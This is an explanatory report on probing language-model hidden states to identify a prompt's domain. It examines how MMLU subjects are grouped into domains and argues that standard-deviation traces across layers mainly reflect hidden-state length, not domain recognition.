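# Identifying a prompt's domain from a language model's hidden states, and whether the signal survives rephrasing

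## How a model turns a prompt into hidden states, and what a probe does

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In doing so, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, which anyone who runs the model on their own machine can copy and study. Researchers train small classifiers on these numbers to see what information they can recover, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable. This report is about recovering the prompt's domain, the field of knowledge it belongs to, such as law, medicine or mathematics.

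In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied two questions in small open models. The first is whether one can read a prompt's domain from the numbers inside the model before it starts to answer. The second is whether that reading stays the same when someone rewords the prompt or puts the question into a different template (the fixed wording and layout around a question). They reported "latent domain-related trajectories", patterns across the model's layers that differ by domain and, by their account, settle in the deeper layers whatever the prompt's style.

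### From a question to a vector

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It might cut "Can a landlord keep a tenant's deposit?" into nine: *Can*, *a*, *landlord*, *keep*, *a*, *tenant*, *'s*, *deposit* and the question mark. The model then replaces each token with its row in the embedding matrix, a table of learned numbers that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In the models that this literature mostly studies, a row holds a few thousand numbers. The two *a*'s get the same row, and *deposit* gets the same row it would get in a question about a calcium deposit in the kidney.

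The rows then pass through a stack of layers. The architecture is the decoder-only transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a running sum. Each token has one vector, and each layer adds to that vector twice. The first addition comes from attention, which takes a weighted sum over the vectors of the token itself and all earlier tokens, after multiplying them by learned matrices. The weights depend on the vectors, so *deposit* can take in a good deal from *landlord* and *tenant* and little from *a*. The second addition comes from a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector without reference to the others. Write h(0) for a token's embedding and h(l) for its vector after layer l. Leaving out some rescaling before each block, the step from one layer to the next is:

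m(l) = h(l−1) + attention(h(l−1) of this token and of all earlier tokens)

h(l) = m(l) + feedforward(m(l))

The vector h(l) is the token's hidden state at layer l. Expanding the two lines shows that h(l) is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer, so each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the hidden state as the same sum.

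After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token, here the question mark, by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model uses them to pick the first token of its answer, perhaps *Generally*.

Engineers call everything up to this point prefill. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the next phase, decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each back in to produce the next, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) explains. For the landlord question, a 32-layer model has computed 9 × 32 = 288 hidden states by the end of prefill, all of which it had to compute anyway to answer.

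### Which of the vectors to use

Most studies keep one hidden state per layer, that of the prompt's final token, because only that state can draw on the whole prompt. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at *landlord* can reflect "Can a landlord" and nothing after it. It is the same vector whether the rest of the question is about deposits or heart disease. The first token's hidden state can reflect none of the text that follows. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage's hidden states to one vector, over 17 properties of text and three models, and found that a classifier given only the first token's state did no better than chance.

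Using the last token's hidden state has a drawback when templates vary, because prompts may end in different tokens. In the prompts of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues, questions from one mathematics dataset end in "Answer:", those from another end in "A:", and those from a third end in their own question mark. The last-token state can draw on the question in all three cases, but it belongs to a different token in each, and that token's embedding carries no information about mathematics.

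The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all tokens at a given layer. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that the average includes many states that could draw on only the first few words. Averaging also dilutes any signal confined to a few tokens. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), however, objects that the last-token state is a bottleneck, because a single vector has to hold all the useful information about a long text.

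The measured differences between mean pooling and the last token are mostly small. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random example that has the property than to a random example that lacks it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across Agarwal's properties, the average AUROC was 0.770 for mean pooling and 0.764 for the last token. Sadeghi and Becker found that the better choice depends on the property. For the truth of an answer, the last token scored higher in all three of their models, by 0.007 to 0.016. For the sentiment of a review, the mean scored higher by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these sentiment differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that averaging does little harm for sentiment because it is spread over the whole review. Domain is probably closer to sentiment than to truth, since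 legal vocabulary tends to appear throughout a legal question, and a domain classifier should lose little with either method.

### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for networks that classify images, and likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Suppose there are K domains. For each domain c the probe has a list of weights w(c), one for every coordinate of the hidden state, and one further number b(c). It computes a score for each domain and turns the scores into probabilities:

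z(c) = w(c) · h(l) + b(c)

P(c) = exp z(c) / (exp z(1) + … + exp z(K))

The dot means multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and summing the results. Statisticians call this multinomial logistic regression. Training adjusts the weights to give the correct domains high probability, by minimizing the average of −log P(correct domain) over the training prompts. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. With four domains and hidden states of 3,000 coordinates, the probe has 12,004 adjustable numbers, while the language model has billions.

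As a toy example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and training has produced the weights (1, −1) for law and (−1, 1) for medicine, with both b's at zero. The probe then assigns a prompt to law whenever the first coordinate is larger than the second. The states below are invented.

| Test prompt | Label | State | Law score | Medicine score | P(law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a landlord keep a tenant's deposit? | law | (2, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
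| Is an oral contract binding? | law | (3, 0.5) | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.99 |
| What causes anaemia? | medicine | (0.5, 2) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Must a surgeon obtain written consent? | medicine | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 |

The probe gets three out of four right, and the question it misses could arguably count as law. If we reword the first prompt as "Is my landlord allowed to hang on to my deposit?" and its state comes out at (1.5, 1.2), the probe still picks law, but the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.65. Whether the reading "stayed the same" depends on whether we compare labels, probabilities or vectors.

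In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states in a standard decoder-only transformer, both at random initialisation and after training. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested.

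Their theorem also matters for the first question, because if every prompt leaves a distinct last-token state, then whatever the words determine about the domain can in principle be recovered from that state. Finding that "the information is there" would then add nothing. A linear probe measures how easily the information can be extracted. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but they don't help someone who has to spot the lion quickly. Many researchers keep their probes linear for this reason. A large enough classifier could learn to recognise the domain by itself, whereas a weighted sum can only pick up information that the model has already made easy to extract. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) gives this as its reason for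 using logistic regression.

A probe's output can also differ from the model's. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight models yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe on the last-token state was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the premises support. The models' own answers, computed from the same token position in the same pass, were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

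### Training prompts, test prompts and chance

A probe's accuracy on its own training prompts means very little, because a linear classifier can generally fit any labels, even random ones, when a hidden state has more coordinates than there are training prompts. So researchers hold some prompts back, train on the rest, and report accuracy on the prompts they held back. When prompts are scarce, they use cross-validation, splitting the data into, say, six parts and training six times, each time testing on the part left out. In this report, a domain is decodable from a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's hidden states for prompts outside the probe's training set.

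Related prompts should all go on the same side of the split between training and test sets. Sadeghi and Becker, whose truthfulness data contain about seven candidate answers per question, kept all the answers to one question together. Ding and Zhang did the same with each prompt and its reversed version. Rewordings should be kept together too. If one wording of the landlord question is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe may succeed because it was trained on that question, and its accuracy will be little evidence that it can identify legal prompts in general.

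Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Random guessing among four domains is right 25% of the time, but real datasets are rarely balanced. The main pool of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues has 7,358 questions, of which 2,528 are biomedical, so a classifier that always answers "biomedical" is right 34% of the time, and a domain probe on that pool has to beat 34%.

A good test score holds only for prompts like those in the test set. Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, because the model has already computed the hidden states and a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing kinds of probe trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, so they had to redesign the probes to handle them (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

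### One probe per layer

Each layer has its own hidden states, so researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer and plot test accuracy against depth. In Alain and Bengio's image networks, accuracy rose at almost every layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured. ResNet-50 was trained to predict the same labels as the probes, so its last layer had to make those labels easy to separate.

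Nobody trains a language model to announce whether a review is positive or a question legal, and its curves tend to look different. Sadeghi and Becker measured the following AUROC values in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers:

| Layer | Truth of an answer | Sentiment of a review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.915 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.979 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.977 |
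| 20 | 0.948 | 0.970 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.963 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.964 |

The score rises over the first third of the model's layers, peaks near the middle and then falls slightly. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that predict whether a mathematics problem has a solution, with peaks in the middle-to-late layers of most models.

Where such a curve is flat, the property is about equally easy to recover from each layer, but the hidden states may still change a great deal between layers. The probe at each layer is trained from scratch, so its weights at layer 20 need not resemble those at layer 14. Even if the two probes are equally accurate, a probe trained at one layer might fail when applied unchanged to the other.

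Training thirty-two probes, one per layer, and reporting the best inflates the result if the same test prompts are used to pick the layer and compute the score. Ding and Zhang avoided this by choosing their layer on a separate set of questions. Picking the best layer gains little when scores vary as little across layers as they do in the table. In all three of Sadeghi and Becker's models, and for every property they probed, the best layer's AUROC was at most 0.006 above that of the layer they had fixed in advance.

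## What counts as a prompt's domain

A prompt's domain is the field of knowledge it belongs to, but this definition is only precise with a fixed list of fields and a rule for assigning prompts to them. Researchers in language processing have agreed on neither. Plank (2016) wrote in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* that "there is no common ground on what constitutes a domain". Some researchers meant differences in vocabulary, while others meant the style, genre and medium of a document. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) quote and criticise another common definition, that a domain is simply a corpus from a specific source. A claim that hidden states separate domains could be about any of these.

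### One problem in three wordings

Take a statistics problem about a drug trial. Of 200 patients on the drug, 30 had a stroke, against 50 of 200 on a placebo. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second, 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. Three people might ask for it like this:

| Setting | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Exam | In a trial, 30 of 200 patients on a drug had a stroke, against 50 of 200 on a placebo. What is the relative risk? A) 0.15 B) 0.25 C) 0.6 D) 1.67 |
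| Chat | hey, 30 of the 200 people on the drug had a stroke and 50 of 200 on placebo, what's the relative risk? |
| Legal brief | Defendant's expert relies on a trial in which 30 of 200 patients who took the drug suffered a stroke, as did 50 of 200 who took a placebo. The Court must determine the relative risk. |

All three need the same calculation and have the same answer, so the domain should be the same too. What differs is mostly genre. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, define genre as a text's communicative purpose and topic as its subject matter. Several other properties are easy to confuse with domain:

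| Property | Meaning | How it could change in the drug-trial problem |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | the particular subject matter | strokes become migraines |
| Genre | the purpose of the text | an exam question becomes an argument in court |
| Register | the level of formality | "had a stroke" becomes "suffered a cerebrovascular accident" |
| Source | the dataset the prompt comes from | a statistics exam, a medical question bank |
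| Format | the layout | someone removes the four options |
| Difficulty | how much training an answer takes | the question asks for a confidence interval as well |
| Kind of reasoning | recall, calculation, applying a rule to a case | "What is a placebo?" needs only recall |

A domain is a topic near the top of a hierarchy of topics. Barrett and colleagues used the Dewey Decimal library system as their hierarchy, which divides science into fields such as astronomy and then divides those fields again.

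Even so, the drug-trial problem could count as mathematics, because its method is statistical, or as medicine, because its vocabulary is medical. The third version adds legal vocabulary, but solving it requires no legal knowledge, so a probe that labels it "law" is detecting its words or genre. Most probing experiments allow only one subject label, but *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of labelled web pages from the company Essential AI, allows a second for cases like this.

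On the open web, properties such as topic, format and education level vary almost independently. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, which reflect style, intent and venue. The overlap between the two labels, measured by normalized mutual information, was about 0.10, where 0 means that neither label carries information about the other and 1 means that each determines the other. *Essential-Web v1.0* has twelve labels per page, including subject, document type, education level and reasoning depth, and the average overlap between pairs of labels was about 0.08. These properties can overlap much more in a benchmark assembled from exams, because each exam usually covers one subject at one level in one layout.

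### Who assigns the label

Barrett and colleagues had twelve people label about 9,000 sentences, with three people labeling each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees. For genre, kappa was 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on passages of five sentences. For ten broad topics it was 0.52 with or without the extra context, and for a hundred finer topics it was about 0.4. These figures are low for a property that researchers often treat as given, though exam questions are probably easier to classify than sentences from conversation, many of which have no topic.

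Language models now do much of this labelling. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, the labelling model agreed less with two stronger models as the subjects became narrower. On a similar kappa scale, agreement was 0.88 for broad fields such as science, 0.81 for mathematics within science and 0.64 for algebra within mathematics. Essential AI also applied its labels to FineMath 3+, a dataset that others had built to collect mathematical web pages. Only 61.9% of the pages were labelled "mathematics", and many of the rest were about physics or economics. A researcher who labels prompts by dataset would have labelled every page "mathematics".

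Sometimes the person who wrote the question picks the label, as in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), whose contributors chose from or added to a list of more than a hundred subjects. Researchers can also write the examples to fit the label. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used sentences from old novels as templates to build examples for probing concepts such as ambition and envy. For each template, a language model wrote two new sentences with the same grammatical structure, one with the concept and one without. The researchers kept only the pairs that a separate prompted classifier labelled as opposites. The same method could produce a legal and a medical question with matching length and layout. This would take more work than downloading a benchmark, but it would make genre and format less likely to be mistaken for domain.

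### Four domains out of MMLU

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues took their labels from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. MMLU has 57 subtasks, such as "virology" and "professional law". Hipolito Garcia and colleagues report choosing 30 subtasks at random and merging them into four domains. The breakdown by subtask below uses the question counts in EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit.

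| Domain | Questions | What it contains | Largest subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,064 | algebra, school and college mathematics, statistics | elementary mathematics, 378 |
| Biomedical | 2,528 | biology, medicine, nutrition, virology, chemistry | high school biology, 310 |
| Law | 1,763 | professional law, international law, jurisprudence | professional law, 1,534 |
| Humanities | 2,003 | history, philosophy, religion, formal logic, fallacies | prehistory, 324 |

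They say the labels follow MMLU's own and point to a file in its code repository. The MMLU paper groups the subjects quite differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put law in the humanities, chemistry and anatomy in science and engineering, human sexuality in the social sciences, and professional medicine under "other".

Formal logic is the hardest subject to place, and three papers make different but defensible choices. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues filed it under humanities, although their appendix calls the mathematics group "Maths and Logical". *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285 graduate disciplines, puts logic under philosophy. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), which also regroups MMLU subjects, lists formal logic under both mathematics and a separate logic heading.

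How subjects are assigned to domains can affect how separate the domains appear. If the hidden states for formal logic resemble those for mathematics, classing formal logic as humanities pulls the humanities average towards mathematics and makes the two domains look closer. Chemistry makes up 303 of the 2,528 biomedical questions (12%) and could do the same to the biomedical average.

In the law domain, 87% of the questions come from professional law, so a classifier that got all of those right and every question on jurisprudence and international law wrong would still score 87%. Law also differs from mathematics in difficulty, since no mathematics subtask is at professional level and more than a third of the mathematics questions are elementary. The source of the questions also varies by subject. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of errors in the benchmark, traced most of the international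 law questions to one textbook and the professional medicine questions to samples from the US medical licensing exam.

The humanities total is hard to reconstruct. The appendix names 29 subtasks, not 30, and the eight in humanities have 1,701 questions by EvalScope's counts. That leaves 302 questions, 15% of the domain, unaccounted for. No MMLU subtask has exactly 302 questions, so one omitted subtask would not explain the gap.

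The selected subtasks also exclude physics, economics, computer science and psychology, the fields most likely to lie between the four domains. Mathematics is easier to separate from medicine when the pool contains no physics or psychology.

A probe could score well even if these four groups were not natural ones. If the hidden states of each subtask form a tight cluster, a probe with a few thousand coordinates could learn almost any grouping of the 29 clusters, including one that put chemistry with law, just as a linear classifier can fit random labels on a small training set. It would still do well on held-out questions from the same subtasks. Leaving a subtask out of training and checking which group the probe assigns it to would be more informative. If a probe never trained on formal logic labels it mathematics, the hidden states don't support filing it under humanities.

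### Why mathematics and medicine overlap

The four domains did not separate equally well. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues summarise each layer by one number and trace that number through the model. In three of their models, Phi-3-mini, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, the traces for mathematics and medicine overlap. They explain the overlap by saying that both fields rely on structured, logical reasoning, whereas law and the humanities are interpretative and narrative. They did not test this explanation experimentally, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

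The law questions used by Hendrycks and colleagues mostly require structured reasoning. They describe legal understanding as applying rules and standards to complex scenarios. In their example, a salesman ignores a "no trespassing" sign and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway, and the question is whether he can recover damages. Formal logic is highly analytical, yet it is in the humanities group. Many medical questions, by contrast, need only recall. One in the medical pool of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues asks whether axonal transport runs forwards, backwards, both ways or neither.

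GPT-3's accuracy also suggests that medicine and mathematics require different abilities. It scored 47.4% on college medicine and 29.9% on elementary mathematics, and nine of its ten worst subtasks were in scientific subjects heavy in mathematics or calculation. It also did poorly on professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues guessed that GPT-3 had learned facts more readily than procedures. This is weak evidence against a shared "analytical" character, because accuracy doesn't directly measure hidden states and GPT-3 is long out of date.

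Prompt length fits the pattern at least as well. *Mobile-MMLU* (2025) reports that MMLU questions average 47 words, while those in European history, which include passages to read, average more than 230. EvalScope reports average prompt lengths by subtask, including five worked examples. Weighted by the number of questions, these averages are about 2,070 characters for mathematics, 2,230 for biomedicine, 4,700 for the listed humanities subtasks and 7,350 for law. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues show prompts without worked examples, which would be much shorter, but the domains probably rank in the same order. The two domains that overlap, mathematics and biomedicine, are also the two with short questions of nearly equal length.

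Numerals could also explain the overlap. When Aharoni and Goldberg clustered sentences from five corpora, 340 of the 597 sentences wrongly placed in the software cluster contained numbers. Shared numerals may therefore make texts from different fields cluster together, and clinical questions often contain many laboratory values. The overlap also varies between models. In Llama2-7B, the traces of all domains except law appear at first glance to fall in similar ranges. One could test the "analytical" explanation by labelling medical questions as recall or calculation and comparing the two kinds. If reasoning explains the overlap, the calculation questions should lie closer to mathematics than recall questions of equal length.

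### From domain clusters to separate labels

The idea that a model might sort text by domain without labels predates current models. Aharoni and Goldberg took 2,000 sentences from each of five corpora: film subtitles, EU legislation, European Medicines Agency documents, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged the final hidden states over each sentence and used a Gaussian mixture model, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the sentences into five clusters without seeing the labels. They then named each cluster after its most common corpus and counted how many sentences matched. The match rate was 88% with BERT, a model whose attention runs in both directions, and 54% with word2vec, which gives a word the same vector in every context. GPT-2, the model in the comparison most similar to today's chat models, reached 38% with its original vectors and 70% after they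 compressed the vectors to fewer coordinates.

Many of the clustering errors were sensible. The clustering put a subtitle mentioning the International Criminal Court with legal text, and a line about "viruses and virus-like organisms" from the legal corpus with medical text. Aharoni and Goldberg took this as evidence that corpora define domains poorly and that clusters would define them better. But they had only corpus labels to score the clusters against, and their corpora differ in genre as much as in subject. Medicine was closest to law in their plots, perhaps because European agencies wrote both corpora, but it is closest to mathematics in MMLU.

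Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, proposed replacing the term "domain" with "variety" because every corpus differs from others along many dimensions at once. Since then, work on organising training data has moved towards naming those dimensions and labelling each separately. Wettig and colleagues compared this approach with clustering. Their 24 clusters captured much of the topic but very little of the format, with overlaps of 0.46 and 0.13 on the normalized scale, and 576 finer clusters gave nearly the same figures. When they used the groupings to choose training data for a small model, its average accuracy over nine tests was 53.2% with clusters and 54.6% with topic and format labels together.

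Hipolito Garcia and colleagues used single domain labels, which they concede is a limitation. A trace may be "an infusion of multiple subdomains reflected in the queries", and the clustering may not carry over to other datasets with the same label. They consider this variability an advantage because it reflects how the model takes in new data. But it also means that their MMLU trace for "law" mostly reflects professional-law exam questions, and the trace may look different for a contract or a tenant's question about a deposit.

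## Summarising each layer by a single number

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues drew their curves for law, medicine and the other domains without a probe. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the hidden states at each layer, then plotted the standard deviation from the first layer to the last. This curve, the trace, needs no training and fits on one plot, but it reduces a vector of 3,072 numbers at each layer of Phi-3-mini to a single number.

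### Pooled and per-prompt traces

Take B prompts, and let h(b, i) be coordinate i of prompt b's hidden state at some layer, with d coordinates in all. The formulas pool over prompts and coordinates together:

M = sum of h(b, i) over all b and i, divided by B × d

V = sum of (h(b, i) − M)² over all b and i, divided by B × d

The height of the curve at that layer is the square root of V. There is no sum over tokens, so each prompt gives one vector per layer, most naturally its last-token state.

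With B = 1, the same formulas give a trace for one prompt. Call its mean m(b) and its variance v(b). The pooled variance then splits into two parts:

V = average of v(b) over the prompts + variance of m(b) between prompts

The second part is tiny in most models, because m(b) is close to zero for nearly every prompt. So the pooled variance is roughly the average of the per-prompt variances, and a few prompts with very large variances can raise it.

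A pooled trace gives one line per domain and doesn't show how much individual prompts overlap. Suppose that at some layer the per-prompt standard deviations average 2.0 for law and 2.2 for medicine, with a spread of 0.5 within each domain. With 2,500 prompts per domain, each average is accurate to about 0.01, so the two lines would be clearly separated. But if both distributions are bell-shaped, a classifier with its cut-off halfway between the averages would be right only 58% of the time. Testing whether a prompt's domain can be identified from its trace requires classifying individual held-out prompts, as with any probe.

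### The published curves

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues ran 5,000 MMLU prompts and 5,000 prompts from other datasets through four decoder-only models: Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. For comparison, they used DeBERTa, an encoder (a model with two-way attention, like BERT).

In the decoder-only models, the standard deviation rises with depth, and the lines for different domains sit at different heights, except that mathematics and medicine overlap. The separation is less clear in Llama2-7B, where most lines are distinguishable only when zoomed in, and the law datasets stand out mainly because their standard deviations vary more. DeBERTa shows no clear pattern. The paper concludes that the trajectories "indicate the model's internal recognition of query domains", and that encoders may not form domain-specific traces in the same way.

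Both conclusions depend on what a standard deviation across coordinates measures.

### The trace is nearly the vector's length

Write h for one hidden state, m for the mean of its coordinates and |h| for its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Expanding the square in the definition of the variance gives:

v = (sum of h(i)²) / d − 2m × (sum of h(i)) / d + m²

The sum of the coordinates divided by d is m, so the last two terms combine to −m²:

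v = |h|² / d − m²

How much the m² term matters depends on the angle θ between h and the vector (1, 1, …, 1), because m = |h| cos θ / √d. Substituting this gives a standard deviation of |h| sin θ / √d. If θ is close to 90 degrees, sin θ is close to 1, so the trace is approximately the length of h divided by the constant √d.

The angle is close to 90 degrees in nearly every model measured so far. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, measured it on a million tokens of Wikipedia text in seven decoder-only models. The average was 89.47 degrees in Llama-2-7B, one of the four models with published traces, and 90.01 in Llama-3-8B. At 89.47 degrees the sine is 0.99996, and the mean of the coordinates is about 1% of their standard deviation. The exception was GPT-2 XL at 101.48 degrees, where the sine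 is still 0.98. Angles near 90 degrees are expected, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and there is no obvious reason for hidden states to align with (1, 1, …, 1).

Gupta and colleagues report an average length of 44.3 for Llama-2-7B's vectors, which have 4,096 coordinates. Dividing by 64, the square root of 4,096, gives a trace of about 0.69.

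What the trace leaves out is direction. Take two hidden states with four coordinates:

| State | Mean | Standard deviation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Their dot product is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular. A linear probe with weights (0, −1, 1, 0) can separate them, but their traces are identical. A 3,072-dimensional space can hold 3,071 mutually perpendicular vectors, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model could represent each of MMLU's 57 subjects with a different one of these vectors, and a probe could separate the subjects perfectly even though they would all have the same trace.

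So overlapping traces don't show that a model fails to distinguish two domains. The overlap between mathematics and medicine, like the overlap in Llama2-7B, shows only that the hidden states have similar lengths. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that Llama2-7B may encode domains "in a more nuanced manner", but the directions of its hidden states could still separate the domains cleanly. The classifier they later used to choose between models worked on the raw hidden states, so it does not have this limitation.

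### The next layer hardly sees the length

The trace also measures a property that the model mostly removes before using the vector. In the four decoder-only models, each attention or feed-forward block first rescales its input. The two common versions of this step are LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then sets the length to √d, and RMSNorm, which only sets the length. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor that is the same for every prompt. If the trace were computed after the rescaling but before this multiplication, it would be 1, or very close to 1, for every prompt at every layer.

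A block therefore produces about the same output for two hidden states with the same direction but different lengths, as Figliolia and Millidge (2026) describe in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. They measure the scale of a hidden state by its length divided by √d, which is nearly the same number as the trace. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of very large coordinates, makes the point more strongly, calling magnitude "close to free" in the forward direction.

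Length still matters when the model adds the block's output back to the unscaled vector. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a state of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a state of length 100 by only 3 degrees. So if a domain's prompts had longer hidden states, those states would be harder for later layers to turn. That would be useful to know, but it would not show that the model recognises the domain.

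Normalisation may also explain why DeBERTa's traces look unpatterned. Like BERT, DeBERTa normalises after adding each block's output, so every layer resets the length of the hidden state itself. The learned factors let the length vary a little with direction, but differences in length between prompts cannot build up over the layers. Its traces would therefore probably look unpatterned even if its hidden states separated the domains perfectly. In Aharoni and Goldberg's clustering, BERT's states separated the corpora better than GPT-2's did, so it seems unlikely that encoders of this type carry little domain information. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues do have other evidence against DeBERTa, since a classifier on its raw states also did badly at choosing models, but the traces should not count as further evidence.

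### Why the curves rise

Rising curves have little to do with domain, because hidden states tend to get longer with depth whatever the text. When a block adds an update u to a state h, the new squared length is:

|h + u|² = |h|² + 2 (h · u) + |u|²

The last term is never negative, so the state gets longer unless the update points against it strongly enough to cancel that term. Figliolia and Millidge argue that in high dimensions updates are unlikely to do this consistently. The size of the updates also matters. If a vector of length 1 receives 64 updates of length 1, two for each of 32 layers, its final length is √65, or about 8, when each update is perpendicular to the running total. The final length is 65 when all the updates point in the vector's original direction.

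Consistent with the argument, vector lengths grew with depth on plain Wikipedia text in all seven models that Gupta and colleagues studied. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, across the layers it analysed. Because models differ so much, comparing the heights of Gemma's and Phi's curves is not a sound way to judge their relative knowledge of law. *LayerRoPE* (2026) goes further and treats the growth as useful to the model, as a learned code for a vector's depth in the stack, which would mean that the shape of the curve carries information about the layer.

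Generic growth can also make domains appear to move apart. If the trace is 1.0 for law and 1.1 for mathematics in an early layer, and every hidden state then grows by a factor of 4.4, the traces become 4.4 and 4.84. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.44, so the lines look much better separated, but mathematics is still 10% above law. Dividing each domain's trace by the average over all domains would remove this effect, as would a logarithmic axis. If the ratios also moved apart in the deeper layers, that would be a real change and would need another explanation.

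### A few very large coordinates

Because the formula squares each coordinate, a few extreme values can dominate the result. Suppose 3,071 of a state's 3,072 coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last one is 100. The squares sum to 3,071 + 10,000 = 13,071, and dividing by 3,072 gives 4.25. The mean is too small to matter, so the standard deviation is 2.06, which means that one coordinate has roughly doubled the trace.

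Values like this are common. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named them and found them in LLaMA2, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, among other models. It defines a coordinate as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues found that 20 of 24 recent open checkpoints still have such coordinates. The largest value was 696,320, in a Gemma 3 model, while the maximums for the Qwen3.5 models were in the hundreds or low thousands.

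These values depend very little on what the text is about. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) replaced them in LLaMA-2-7B and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 5.13 to 8,977, while setting them to their average over other texts left it at 5.13. The model needs these values, but it predicts just as well when they are the same for every input. Mistral-7B behaved the same way. Including them in the trace would raise the curve for all domains alike and make real differences harder to see.

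Whether massive activations enter the summary depends on the token. They usually sit on the first token, on punctuation, or on words with little meaning such as "of". *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) locates them using the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In Phi-3-mini they appeared only at the first token. In Mistral-7B they appeared at the first full stop, but moved to the beginning-of-sequence token when the prompt had one, as most do. A trace of last-token states should therefore miss them in these two models. This is less certain for Llama-2-7B, where the first full stop kept its massive activations even with a beginning-of-sequence token. A one-sentence prompt that ends in its only full stop could therefore have massive activations at its last token, but a longer prompt would not.

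Oh and colleagues traced massive activations to layer 2 in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and to layer 3 in Phi-3-mini, after which they persist almost to the final layer. A trace dominated by massive activations would therefore jump at that early layer and then stay roughly level. Standard deviations that keep rising with depth look more like ordinary growth in the length of the hidden states.

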